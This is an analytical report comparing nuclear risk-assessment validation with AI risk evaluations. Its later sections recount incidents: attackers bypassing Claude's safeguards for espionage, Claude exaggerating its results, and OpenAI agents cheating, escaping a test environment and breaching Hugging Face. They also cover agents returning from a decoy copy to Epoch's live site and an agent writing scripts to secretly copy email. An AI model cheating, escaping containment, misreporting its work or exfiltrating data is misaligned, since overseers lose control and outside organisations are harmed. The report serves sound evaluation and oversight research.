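The bias and variance both equal 1 for a perfect model. A model that predicts half the measured concentration at every sensor has a bias of 2 and a variance of 1.6, and doubling its output would correct the error. A model that predicts half the measured concentration at half of the sensors and double at the rest has the same variance but a bias of 1, so the bias alone would not reveal its errors.

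At any given distance, the predicted peak concentrations spanned up to one or two orders of magnitude around the measurements. No type of model was clearly best, and some simple charts did as well as some detailed simulations. Given appropriate inputs, most models met the usual standards for agreement with data. But teams using the same model usually made different predictions, so a model that has passed such a test can still predict poorly if the user chooses the wrong inputs. In the reactor studies, too, the result depended on the analysts as well as the method.

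In a field trial, the organisers choose the release and record the weather. An analyst assessing a future accident has to guess the size of the hole, the wind and the temperature, so the errors are likely to be larger. The trials were also decades old when the comparison began, and some modellers may have known the results or developed their models with them, which makes the comparison a weaker test than Halden's blind predictions. The measurements also check only how the gas spreads and provide no evidence about how often a tank ruptures.

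### Novices in a biology laboratory

For AI, the closest equivalent to these experiments is a randomised trial of uplift. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a working laboratory. The 153 participants had little laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. Seventy-seven, chosen at random, could use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, while the other 76 had only the internet. The developers' filters for dangerous biological requests were switched off.

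The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They worked alone on five tasks that together model producing a virus from its genetic sequence. They had a fully equipped laboratory and safety training, but nobody told them which methods or materials to use. Assessors judged their work without knowing who had used AI.

Hong and colleagues registered their main measure in advance, which was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 participants with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Chance could easily explain the difference.

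But so few people finished that the trial could have missed a large effect. If AI had doubled the completion rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial of this size would have found a statistically significant improvement less than half the time. The lack of a significant difference therefore doesn't show that AI gave no uplift.

Other results suggest that the models helped a little. The group with AI had a higher success rate in four of the five tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, a difference just short of statistical significance. Participants with AI succeeded at that task about six days sooner on average. Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the group with AI had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

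Hong and colleagues combined this evidence by fitting a statistical model to all five tasks. They estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success in a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Both no uplift (a factor of 1) and a doubling are well inside that interval. They chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it carries less weight than the measure they had preregistered.

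### What the written tests implied

Many people had expected a larger effect because models had done so well in written tests. In one test of practical virology questions, the best model scored higher than 94% of expert virologists. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for some problems. Only some of the novices could use AI models, which were from about the same period as those in the laboratory trial. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The novices with AI also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four tests with expert scores.

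| | Computer-based problems | Laboratory tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 57 | 153 |
| What counted as success | Correct answers | Completed physical work |
| Estimated improvement with AI | 4.16 times | 1.42 times |
| 95% interval | 2.63 to 6.87 | 0.74 to 2.62 |

Suppose a novice without AI has a 5% chance of completing a laboratory task. An evaluator who applied the computer-based result would expect AI to raise that chance to 21%. The estimate based on the laboratory result is about 7%, with an interval from 4% to 13%.

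The two ratios may not be directly comparable. Zhang and colleagues describe a roughly fourfold improvement on one test as the most extreme case, yet their overall figure, 4.16, is slightly higher, possibly because it is a ratio of odds. If so, it could correspond to a rise in accuracy from 20% to 51%, which is only about 2.5 times. The studies also differed in their participants, and in the computer-based study just ten people answered most of the written questions. The gap between written tests and laboratory work is probably real, but the two ratios may exaggerate it.

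Part of the gap comes from skills a written test can't measure, such as handling equipment and keeping samples clean. Both groups in the laboratory rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. Another part comes from how people use the models. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often scored higher than novices using them. In the laboratory, the models often gave wrong details for one of the tasks, and participants with AI ordered the right materials no more often than those without it.

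These two causes have different implications for future risk because better models won't improve anyone's manual dexterity, but they may make fewer mistakes and take less skill to use. That could increase the uplift even if scores on written tests hardly changed.

### How the trial differs from misuse

Hong and colleagues gave the participants some advantages that a person planning an attack might lack: a laboratory, equipment, materials, and access to models without the usual filters. The trial also covered only part of what an attacker would need to do. But the participants had only eight weeks, had to work alone, and had less reason to persist than somebody with a serious aim. It is hard to say whether these differences make the measured uplift too high or too low.

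The participants were also novices, so we can't infer from the results how much AI would help a trained biologist or an organised group. The trial ended six months before the results appeared and more than a year before OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra. Such trials are likely to lag behind the newest models, because participants need weeks to do the work and researchers need months to analyse it. Evaluators can reduce the problem by running a smaller trial with the same tasks for each new generation of models. Changes in the results between generations would then be informative even if the absolute figures were not.

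### Simulated networks

A simulated network lets evaluators count successful attacks without harming anyone, as the Halden simulator let analysts count operators' failures. AISI's results for Cooling Tower and Zero Energy showed that the number of successful attacks can change quickly.

A cyber range probably leaves out less than a written biology test does. An attacker works through a computer in either case, and a model can carry out the steps itself instead of explaining them to a novice. But AISI's networks still differ from real ones in ways that push the results in different directions:

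| How the Zero Energy test differs from a real attack | Likely effect on the measured success rate |
|---|---|
| No security team answers the alarms | Too high |
| AISI had switched off one of the Windows protections | Too high |
| A router fault let the models skip a stage | Too high |
| The model starts inside the network | Too high, since it doesn't have to break in first |
| No human attacker helps when the model gets stuck | Too low |
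| Attackers can keep improving their methods | Too low |
| The network belongs to one fictional company | Could go either way for other networks |

Adding up these effects would require measurements that AISI hasn't published. One way to get them would be to compare how often human professionals, whom companies already pay to attack their networks with permission, succeed on simulated and real networks. If, for example, they succeeded in 90% of attempts on a simulated network but only 30% on comparable real ones, an evaluator would have reason to expect a model's success rate to fall too, though perhaps by a different amount, since a model may be better or worse than people at avoiding detection. Alternatively, AISI could add a security team to the simulation and measure how much the models' success rate fell.

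GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both succeeded in every completed run on Zero Energy, so the test can't show which model is more capable. The easiest actions at Halden caused the same problem. The Zero Energy test may also fail to show any further improvement. Evaluators need some tasks that models complete only part of the time, and they have to keep replacing those tasks as models improve.

AISI seldom uses the outcomes of its tests to score anyone's predictions. At Halden, the crews' results showed which risk analyses were wrong. AISI's results could likewise show which claims based on simpler tests are wrong. Before a new model attempts a range, several evaluators could look at its scores on hacking puzzles and separately predict how often it will succeed. AISI's mistaken prediction about Zero Energy is one informal result of this kind. It was too optimistic, like many of the Halden teams'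 estimates for the hardest actions, but one case doesn't show that AISI's experts are usually too optimistic.

### Weighting experts by their past accuracy

Some steps between a test score and harm, such as the number of people who will attempt an attack, can't be simulated, so analysts usually ask experts to estimate them. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method for deciding how far to trust each expert. The analyst mixes the real questions with test questions from the same field, whose answers the analyst knows but the experts don't. Each expert's answers to the test questions determine how much weight that expert's estimates get.

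For each quantity, an expert gives three numbers. The expert thinks there is a 5% chance that the true value lies below the first, a 50% chance that it lies below the second and a 95% chance that it lies below the third. These numbers divide the possible values into four intervals. If the expert's probabilities are right, the true answers should fall into the four intervals 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. Call these expected shares p₁ to p₄, and call the actual shares over N test questions s₁ to s₄. The distance between them is

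D = Σ sᵢ × ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

For an expert whose probabilities are right, 2ND approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The calibration score is the probability that such an expert would do at least as badly by chance. It is 1 for a perfect match and close to 0 for an expert who is clearly miscalibrated.

An expert could be well calibrated but give ranges too wide to be useful. Cooke therefore adds an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. Each expert's weight is proportional to the product of the calibration and information scores, and experts whose calibration score falls below a chosen minimum get no weight.

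Here are three invented experts who have each answered 20 test questions:

| | Expert A | Expert B | Expert C |
|---|---|---|---|
| True answers below the 5% value | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Between the 5% and 50% values | 9 | 8 | 5 |
| Between the 50% and 95% values | 9 | 7 | 5 |
| Above the 95% value | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Calibration score | 1 | 0.27 | 0.00014 |
| Information score | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Share of the total weight | 71.5% | 28.5% | 0.02% |

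Expert C gives the narrowest ranges, but half of the true answers fall outside them, when only a tenth should. Cooke's weights therefore give C almost no influence on the result, even without a minimum calibration score, whereas equal weights would give C a third.

The method assumes that experts who do well on the test questions will also do well on the real ones. This is plausible when the questions are alike, but the real questions about AI concern events that have never happened. The Halden study gives some reason for caution, because the first accident could have served as test questions for the second, yet some teams improved between the two and others got worse. Luck also affects the scores. With only ten test questions, a perfectly calibrated expert has a 7% chance of looking overconfident because three or more true answers fall outside the expert's 90% ranges.

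To test experts on AI and cyberattacks, analysts could ask them about unpublished evaluation results or about incident statistics due within a few months. The answers would show which experts are overconfident about the subject in general, but would provide less evidence about who is right on a question such as how many criminal groups will take up hacking once AI makes it easier.

### Detailed or direct estimates of cyber risk

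Murray and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI examined more than 20 benchmarks for their cyber risk models and chose Cybench and BountyBench. BountyBench uses real software flaws that companies had paid outsiders to find. They split each attack into the steps an attacker has to complete. For each step, the nine experts estimated how likely an attacker would be to succeed with an AI model that could solve benchmark tasks up to a given difficulty. The experts then discussed their disagreements with the help of experienced forecasters and gave a second set of estimates.

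Cooke's method gives less weight to experts who do badly on questions with known answers, while SaferAI's procedure relies on discussion to improve everyone's estimates. Discussion can clear up misunderstandings, which caused much of the disagreement in ASSURANCE. But if all the experts share a mistaken belief, discussing it may only make them more confident. Test questions could expose the mistake if they tested that belief.

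In a public online discussion of the models, a critic questioned whether analysts should split the risk into so many parts. He suggested describing an AI model's abilities to the experts in detail and asking them directly how much damage the AI model would cause in a year. He mainly argued that the detailed models leave out how attackers and defenders react. If attacks become more profitable, more people will attempt them, and if losses rise, companies will spend more on defence.

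A damage estimate can be wrong if it treats factors that affect each other as independent. Suppose 100 attackers each make ten attempts a year, 1% of attempts succeed and each success causes $1 million of damage. The expected damage is $10 million a year. If AI doubles the success rate, a model that assumes independence estimates $20 million. If the higher success rate also attracts twice as many attackers, the expected damage is $40 million. If defenders then bring the success rate back to 1%, it falls to $20 million.

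SaferAI's researchers replied that experts find narrow questions easier to answer, and cited older research in which splitting a question into parts improved estimates. They also worried that experts who answer one broad question may each have a different scenario in mind without realising it. A detailed model shows which parts of an attack contribute most to the risk, which can help people choose safeguards. The researchers agreed that relying on two benchmarks was a serious limitation and that their models treated the factors as independent. Experts' time was limited, so they hadn't compared the two approaches, but they hoped to use direct estimates to check the detailed ones.

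The critic also objected to SaferAI's point that experts agree more easily on narrow questions. If experts agree on every part but disagree about the total, he argued, they must disagree with the model that combines the parts, and the procedure hides this. That seems right when the experts have the same scenario in mind, but as SaferAI's researchers answered, the disagreement about the total may come from a misunderstanding when they don't. The simplest remedy is to ask experts to estimate both the parts and the total, and to publish any difference between the two results.

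In the Halden study, teams that broke an action into parts and left out diagnosis underestimated how often crews would fail, which supports the critic's concern about missing factors. But the methods that relied most on expert judgement of a whole scenario didn't produce better estimates. Although these methods often described the difficulties well, the NRC rated their quantitative performance as modest and recommended combining their broad analysis with a more structured calculation.

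No one has yet tested either approach this way for AI. SaferAI could ask one group of experts to estimate, step by step, how often a new model will break into a simulated network, ask another group to estimate the overall success rate directly, and compare both estimates with the model's actual success rate. This test would leave out how attackers and defenders react, which is the critic's main concern, so even if the step-by-step estimate were closer, that wouldn't show which approach better predicts yearly damage.

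## What a few incidents and near misses can test

Nuclear engineers have compared risk estimates with real accidents since 1979, when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Less than four years earlier, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission had published the Reactor Safety Study, the first large probabilistic risk assessment of nuclear power plants. AI developers have now had a few serious incidents, and evaluators can make the same comparison.

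### The Reactor Safety Study and Three Mile Island

The Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400) estimated that a reactor's core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation, and the NRC presented the resulting risks to the public as comparatively small. In 1978 a committee under the physicist Harold Lewis criticised how the study had treated human error, fires and earthquakes. Lewis told the NRC that the uncertainties were too large for him to say anything useful about reactors from the study. According to its own history, the NRC withdrew its support for the study's summary in January 1979 and warned against uncritical use of the absolute figures.

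Two months later, on 28 March, a cooling pump at Three Mile Island's second reactor failed, and the backup pumps didn't work because of an unauthorised maintenance procedure. A relief valve opened to lower the pressure and then stuck open, but the control panel showed it as closed. Water escaped through the valve, the operators shut down pumps that the reactor needed, and part of the core melted.

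| WASH-1400 in 1975 | Three Mile Island in 1979 | Result for the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Small leaks of coolant matter more, and large ones less, than engineers had thought | A small leak led to the meltdown | Supported |
| The plant would contain severe core damage | Melted fuel stayed in the reactor vessel, and the public received no significant dose | Supported |
| No listed accident in which operators misread a meter and turn off pumps they need | The operators turned off pumps they needed | Incomplete |
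| A core melts about once in 20,000 reactor-years | One core melted | Hardly tested |

According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, WASH-1400 regained its credibility because it had identified weaknesses that led to the Three Mile Island accident. That is fair about the causes, but the analysts had studied a reactor of a different design, so the NRC's history cautions against directly comparing the sequence of events they analyzed with the one that occurred.

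A German team later applied similar techniques to the Biblis nuclear plant and got similar results. But it was the accident that exposed the omission in WASH-1400 and prompted much research on operators' mistakes.

### The dispute over core-damage rates

The physicist Robert Budnitz, who sat on Lewis's committee, said about 40 years later that the frequencies in WASH-1400 were "more or less right". By then there was more experience to compare them with. In *Severe Nuclear Accidents and Learning Effects*, Rose and Sweeting (2016) counted four core melts in 14,766 reactor-years at the world's power reactors up to the end of 2011. That is one in 3,700 reactor-years, with a 95% interval from one in 1,442 to one in 13,548. If the true rate for all these reactors had been one in 20,000, the probability of four or more core melts would have been only 0.7%.

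However, the analysts had studied American reactors, and only one of the four accidents happened in the United States. American reactors had run for 3,731 reactor-years. At the estimated rate of one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of at least one in 3,731 is 17%, so the American record is compatible with the estimate. It is also compatible with any rate from one in 670 to one in 147,000. Budnitz may be right, but a single accident is little evidence that he is.

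The rate for the whole world depends on what analysts count. Raju (2014), in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*, used a different list of accidents and counted it in several ways:

| What counts as an accident | Number | One per |
|---|---|---|
| Rose and Sweeting: core melts, Fukushima as one | 4 | 3,700 reactor-years |
| Raju: core damage, Fukushima as three | 8 | 1,906 reactor-years |
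| Raju: core damage, Fukushima as one | 6 | 2,541 reactor-years |
| Raju: large releases, Fukushima as three | 5 | 3,049 reactor-years |
| Raju: large releases, Fukushima as one | 3 | 5,082 reactor-years |

The two lists have only Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima in common. Rose and Sweeting include a 1967 accident at Dumfries in Scotland. Raju leaves it out but includes two accidents at Saint-Laurent in France and one at Greifswald in East Germany. Researchers can't check either list against an official one, because the International Atomic Energy Agency doesn't keep a complete historical record of core damage. Its member states have to report serious events, but the agency keeps the reports public for only 12 months.

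Raju considers it incorrect to count Fukushima as one accident, because each of the three damaged reactors contributes its own reactor-years to the total. Rose and Sweeting count it as one because a single tsunami caused all three meltdowns. Three is the right count for estimating how many reactors suffer damage per reactor-year. But the usual formulas for confidence intervals assume that events are independent, so counting the three meltdowns separately makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

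Raju mainly disputes the much lower figures that manufacturers have published for newer designs. Areva estimated core damage once in 1.4 million reactor-years for its EPR, and Westinghouse once in two million for its AP1000. Raju calculates that the record rules out rates this low with near certainty, even if safety has improved a great deal. He attributes the gap to common causes of failure that the analysts' models leave out. At Fukushima, the tsunami disabled 12 of 13 backup generators. If each had a one-in-ten chance of failing in a year and they failed independently, the chance of losing 12 would be about one in 100 billion.

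The weakness in Raju's argument is that neither new design had begun operating by 2012, when his record ends. The accidents refute such low rates for the older reactors, but WASH-1400 had given those reactors a much higher rate. They count against the new estimates only if analysts of new plants are still making the same kinds of mistake. Scientists for Global Responsibility's *Statistically assessing of the risks of commercial nuclear energy* also reports that costly nuclear events became much less frequent after Chernobyl and then stayed roughly constant in frequency, so an average over the whole history may be too high for current reactors.

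### How the precursor programme scores a near miss

Lewis's committee had recommended that analysts study near misses with the techniques of WASH-1400. After Three Mile Island, the NRC set up a programme to do this. It calls an event that could have led to core damage a precursor. NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) sets out the procedure:

1. Plant operators send the NRC a report when, for example, a safety system fails or certain faults shut the reactor down.
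2. The Idaho National Laboratory checks each report against a list of criteria and drops about 85% of them.
3. An analyst examines the rest and drops any that simple calculations show to have carried little risk.
4. For those that remain, the analyst takes the NRC's risk model of that particular plant and marks as failed whatever failed in the event. The analyst then recalculates the probability of core damage, allowing for repairs that the crew could have made.
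5. A second analyst and NRC managers review the result, and the plant's operator has 30 days to comment.

The result is a conditional core damage probability, which is how likely core damage was, given what had already gone wrong. If a safety system was out of order but nothing happened that required it, the analyst instead calculates how much the fault raised the probability of core damage while it lasted.

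The chemical plant from the earlier event tree illustrates both calculations. Suppose that the pipe leaks, the valve fails and the operators close the line by hand. Nobody is harmed, but the operators fail one time in ten, so the conditional probability of a release was 0.1. Suppose instead that engineers find the valve has been stuck for three months, during which the pipe did not leak. The probability of a release in those months was 0.25 × 0.01 × 0.1, or 0.00025, which is 0.000245 higher than the 0.000005 it would have been if the valve had worked normally.

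The NRC usually counts an event as a precursor if the conditional probability of core damage is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least one in 1,000. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, an event for which the NRC puts that probability at one in 1,000. A relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island 18 months later, with much worse results. If the programme had existed in 1977, it might have alerted other operators to the problem.

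Near misses can also show that a record without accidents owes something to luck. In 1975 an engineer at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama was using a candle to look for air leaks and started a fire that damaged the cables of many safety systems. In 1978 faulty instruments at Rancho Seco in California misled operators about how much water the steam generators held. The NRC puts the conditional probability of core damage at 0.4 for the first event and 0.3 for the second. Neither damaged a core, but together they amount to 0.7 expected core-damage accidents. A few events often account for most of the total risk. According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025), two of the 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024 accounted for about 65% of it.

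Apostolakis and Mosleh (1979) estimated the core-melt rate from experience, including near misses, and then used Bayes' theorem to update the estimate with the WASH-1400 figure. They treated that figure as an expert's opinion and took account of the critics when they modeled the expert's credibility.

A conditional probability still depends on a risk model that could be wrong. In the chemical example, the plant's staff saw the pipe leak and the valve fail, but the operators' one-in-ten chance of failure is still a judgement. If they would have failed nine times in ten, the near miss was nine times as dangerous as the analyst calculated. A near miss tests only the steps that happened. The NRC does use precursors to correct its models, for example by adding common causes of failure that analysts had overlooked.

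### What one event can establish

Suppose that one severe AI incident of a certain kind happens in two years. Rose and Sweeting's method gives a 95% interval for the yearly rate r. The lower limit is the rate at which one or more events would have a probability of only 2.5%:

1 − e^(−2r) = 0.025, so r = 0.013

The upper limit is the rate at which one event or none would have that probability:

e^(−2r) × (1 + 2r) = 0.025, so r = 2.8

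The true rate could therefore be anywhere from about once in 79 years to nearly three times a year.

One event is much stronger evidence against a claim that such events almost never happen than a quiet period is for it. The chance of exactly one event in two years is 0.0002 if the rate is one in 10,000 years, and 0.27 if the rate is one a year. Seeing one event multiplies the odds in favour of the higher rate by about 1,350, whereas two quiet years would have divided them by only about seven.

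An AI incident can also support or contradict a specific claim about a model's capability (what it can do) or its propensity (what it tends to do). CSIS points out that either can be dangerous without the other. A model may obediently help a criminal, or it may break rules but lack the skill to do much damage.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

In late 2024, US AISI and UK AISI reported that they could get past the safeguards of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and that the model handled only basic hacking tasks well. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used a later version of Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort money from them.

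In November 2025 Anthropic reported a larger case, which it had detected in mid-September. A group that Anthropic believed to be working for the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and broken into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work, with people stepping in for a few important decisions. Claude also exaggerated its results and sometimes reported login details that didn't work.

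This case supports the two institutes' finding that outsiders could get past Claude's safeguards, though it involved a later model. It also supports the inference that a capable model is useful to attackers, because a well-resourced group chose to rely on it. Tests on simulated networks can't show that. The case doesn't contradict the earlier model's modest hacking results, since the attackers used a newer model and directed it.

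The case does not measure uplift, because nobody knows how many of the 30 organisations the group would have broken into without Claude. It also isn't much evidence about Claude's propensity to break rules, because the attackers hid their purpose from it. Anthropic published a rough number of targets, which is rare. If the small number of successes was three, for example, the success rate was 10%, with a 95% interval from 2% to 27%. But the account comes from Anthropic alone, and outsiders can't check its estimate of how much work Claude did.

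### The breach of Hugging Face

CSIS and Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* supply most of the dates for the attack by OpenAI's agents in July 2026. The table adds what evaluators had published beforehand:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | AISI reports that the length of hacking task that leading models can complete alone is doubling every few months |
| June | METR reports unusually frequent cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol |
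| Weeks before the breach | OpenAI's models in training, working on tasks that are impossible by mistake, coordinate through shared systems in order to cheat, and cause an outage |
| 11–13 July | Agents in a hacking evaluation leave their test environment and break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 19 July | OpenAI detects suspicious activity on its own systems |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses the breach |

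The breach is stronger evidence of capability than a success on a cyber range, because the target was a real company with its own defences. It shows that models can break into networks outside simulations. It broadly supports AISI's warning of rapid progress, but one success can't confirm a doubling time. It also doesn't show how often such attacks would succeed against other companies, and it isn't evidence about uplift, since no human attacker was involved.

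METR's finding on propensity looks like a correct warning, because the agents broke into Hugging Face partly to get information that would help them cheat on the evaluation. But METR had tested a public model, whereas the agents behind the earlier outage were models in training, so the breach doesn't test METR's figures for GPT-5.6 Sol. It does support the broader claim that cheating in tests can lead to more serious rule-breaking.

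The breach plainly contradicts one assumption, that the test environment isolated the agents. OpenAI described their actions as an unintended by-product of trying to solve the evaluation, while the computer scientist Stuart Russell called the episode a significant loss of control. Both descriptions can be true, because a United Nations panel on AI defines loss of control as a situation in which people can't reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system, whatever the system's aim. OpenAI didn't detect the suspicious activity until about a week after the attack began, which fits the part of that definition about constraining a system.

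The outage before the breach resembles the stuck valve at Davis-Besse. According to a timeline that CSIS cites, OpenAI patched the immediate flaws and resumed training, and within days the agents had recreated their communication channel. They later used it in the breach. An analyst following the NRC's approach would have asked, even after the patch, how likely a breach of an outside company was, given that the agents had already worked together to get around restrictions.

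### Two cases from the autumn of 2026

In October, the research company Trajectory Labs asked AI agents to obtain official answers to nonexistent problems from FrontierMath, Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark. The task was impossible, but the agents were repeatedly told never to give up. AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, which relays a BleepingComputer report, says that about 40 agents began probing Epoch's live website on 20 October. In three hours they sent 36,411 requests to a decoy that Epoch had prepared and tried more than 200 times to reach confidential records. When the researchers moved the experiment to a copy of the website, some agents recognised the copy and returned to the real site.

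The October case fits METR's view that wording affects how often a model cheats, but nobody ran the same agents without the order to keep trying, so we can't tell how much the wording mattered. The case also gives some support to the concern that models can tell a test from real use. Trajectory Labs said the agents ran on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch could not confirm this independently, so it's hard to compare the case with any evaluation of that model.

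On 18 November OpenAI disclosed a near miss from a few weeks earlier. After its working memory was reset, an agent wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient but never ran them. Writing such scripts takes little skill, so the case is evidence about propensity rather than capability, and the behaviour differs from the cheating that METR had measured. OpenAI suspects, but isn't sure, that the behaviour came from training the model to resist hostile instructions hidden in the material it reads. If so, a safety measure caused a new hazard. Evaluators could easily leave such a cause off their lists, as WASH-1400 left out the operators' mistake.

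### Why the record can mislead

Few incidents reach the public quickly or in detail. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports on a list of 59 incidents between July 2025 and September 2026 in which AI agents did harm that their operators hadn't intended. Manifold, a security company that sells protection against such incidents, compiled the list. The median time from an agent's first action to disclosure was 70 days. If that delay is typical, about half of the incidents that will eventually become public are not yet public 70 days after they begin, so recent months look quieter than they were.

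Lists like Manifold's also leave out the misuse that many dangerous-capability evaluations are about. Tribune Online's *What Happens When Autonomous AI Agents Go Rogue?* excludes attacks that people directed, although it calls them much more common. A developer can find its own agents' misconduct in its logs, but it has no logs of what a criminal does with an open model on private computers.

Better reporting can make a safe operator look dangerous. Rose and Sweeting compared the number of known nuclear incidents in each country with its reactor-years. At the rate in other countries, the United States would have had about 15 known incidents, but it had 54. The data can't show whether American plants had more incidents or Americans recorded more of them. An AI developer that searches its old transcripts thoroughly may also appear worse than one that doesn't.

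Calculating a success rate requires the number of attempts, even with a complete list of successful attacks. If AI helped attackers succeed ten times in a year, the success rate could be 50% after 20 attempts or 0.05% after 20,000. A 50% rate would suggest a very capable model, while a 0.05% rate would suggest a weak one with many users. Developers can count some attempts on their own services, as Anthropic did in the espionage case, but attackers also use multiple accounts or models from several companies.

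A correct warning can also look false because people acted on it. Suppose an evaluator warns that a new model will probably lead to a severe attack within a year, and the developer responds with safeguards that prevent nine out of ten such attacks:

| | If the warning is right | If it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an attack without the new safeguards | 50% | 5% |
| Chance of an attack with them | 5% | 0.5% |
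| Chance of a quiet year with them | 95% | 99.5% |

If someone gave the warning a 50% chance of being right, a year without incidents should lower that only to 49%. Ignoring the safeguards would wrongly lower it to 34%. But the year doesn't support the warning either, since a year without incidents was slightly more likely if the warning was wrong. Blocked attempts are better evidence. If the safeguards stopped many skilled attempts that the model would otherwise have helped to complete, the warning was probably right. Evaluators make this easier to check when they state in advance what they expect to happen with and without the safeguards.

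### Incident-reporting duties

AI developers now have some legal duties to report incidents, but these are narrower than the duties of American nuclear operators:

| | US nuclear plants | California's SB 53 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| What requires a report | Certain shutdowns and failures of safety systems, even if nobody comes to harm | Deaths or injuries from a stolen or uncontrolled model, other catastrophic harm, or certain deception of the developer by a model | Serious harm to people, rights or property, disruption of critical infrastructure, or a serious cybersecurity breach |
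| Usual deadline | 60 days | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | 2 to 15 days for the first report, depending on the harm |
| Near misses | Yes | Mostly no | Mainly those connected with a serious incident |
| Content | What failed and why | Date, short description, why it qualifies, and whether the developer was using the model internally | Model, chain of events and root cause |

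California's law would probably not have required OpenAI to report the outage that preceded the Hugging Face breach, because the outage hurt nobody. The breach is a harder case. It injured nobody either, and the law's clause on deception excludes evaluations designed to bring out deception. The EU Code fits the breach better because it mentions serious cybersecurity breaches, although lawyers could dispute how it applies to a model still in training.

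To use an incident for validation, evaluators need to know the exact model and version, which safeguards were on, how many other runs or attempts there were, and what tests had shown beforehand. The EU Code covers the first two fairly well. California's list of required contents includes none of the four. Voluntary disclosure doesn't fill the gap. Of the 59 incidents in Manifold's list, only about seven (12%) come with the exact model and version, and 24% come with a full account of the root cause. Evaluators could therefore match only those seven or so with tests of exactly the same model.

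The reports are also hard for outsiders to use. Regulators in California and the EU may keep what they receive confidential, and California plans to publish only anonymised totals. Secrecy has a purpose, since an early public account could help other attackers before the developer has fixed the vulnerability. Hal Lonas of the identity-checking company Trulioo told IT Brew that 70 days is too long, but that a fair delay depends on the incident and on how long the repair takes. A confidential report within days and a public one after the repair would meet both concerns. The NRC already does something similar. It shares its draft analysis with the plant's operator before publishing the final version, and NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* describes a public database of every precursor.

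Regulators also need a way to find events that nobody reports. The NRC identified ten precursors in 2024, nine of them from operators' reports. Its inspectors found the tenth, a failed emergency generator at the Waterford plant in Louisiana. The operator had filed no event report for it.
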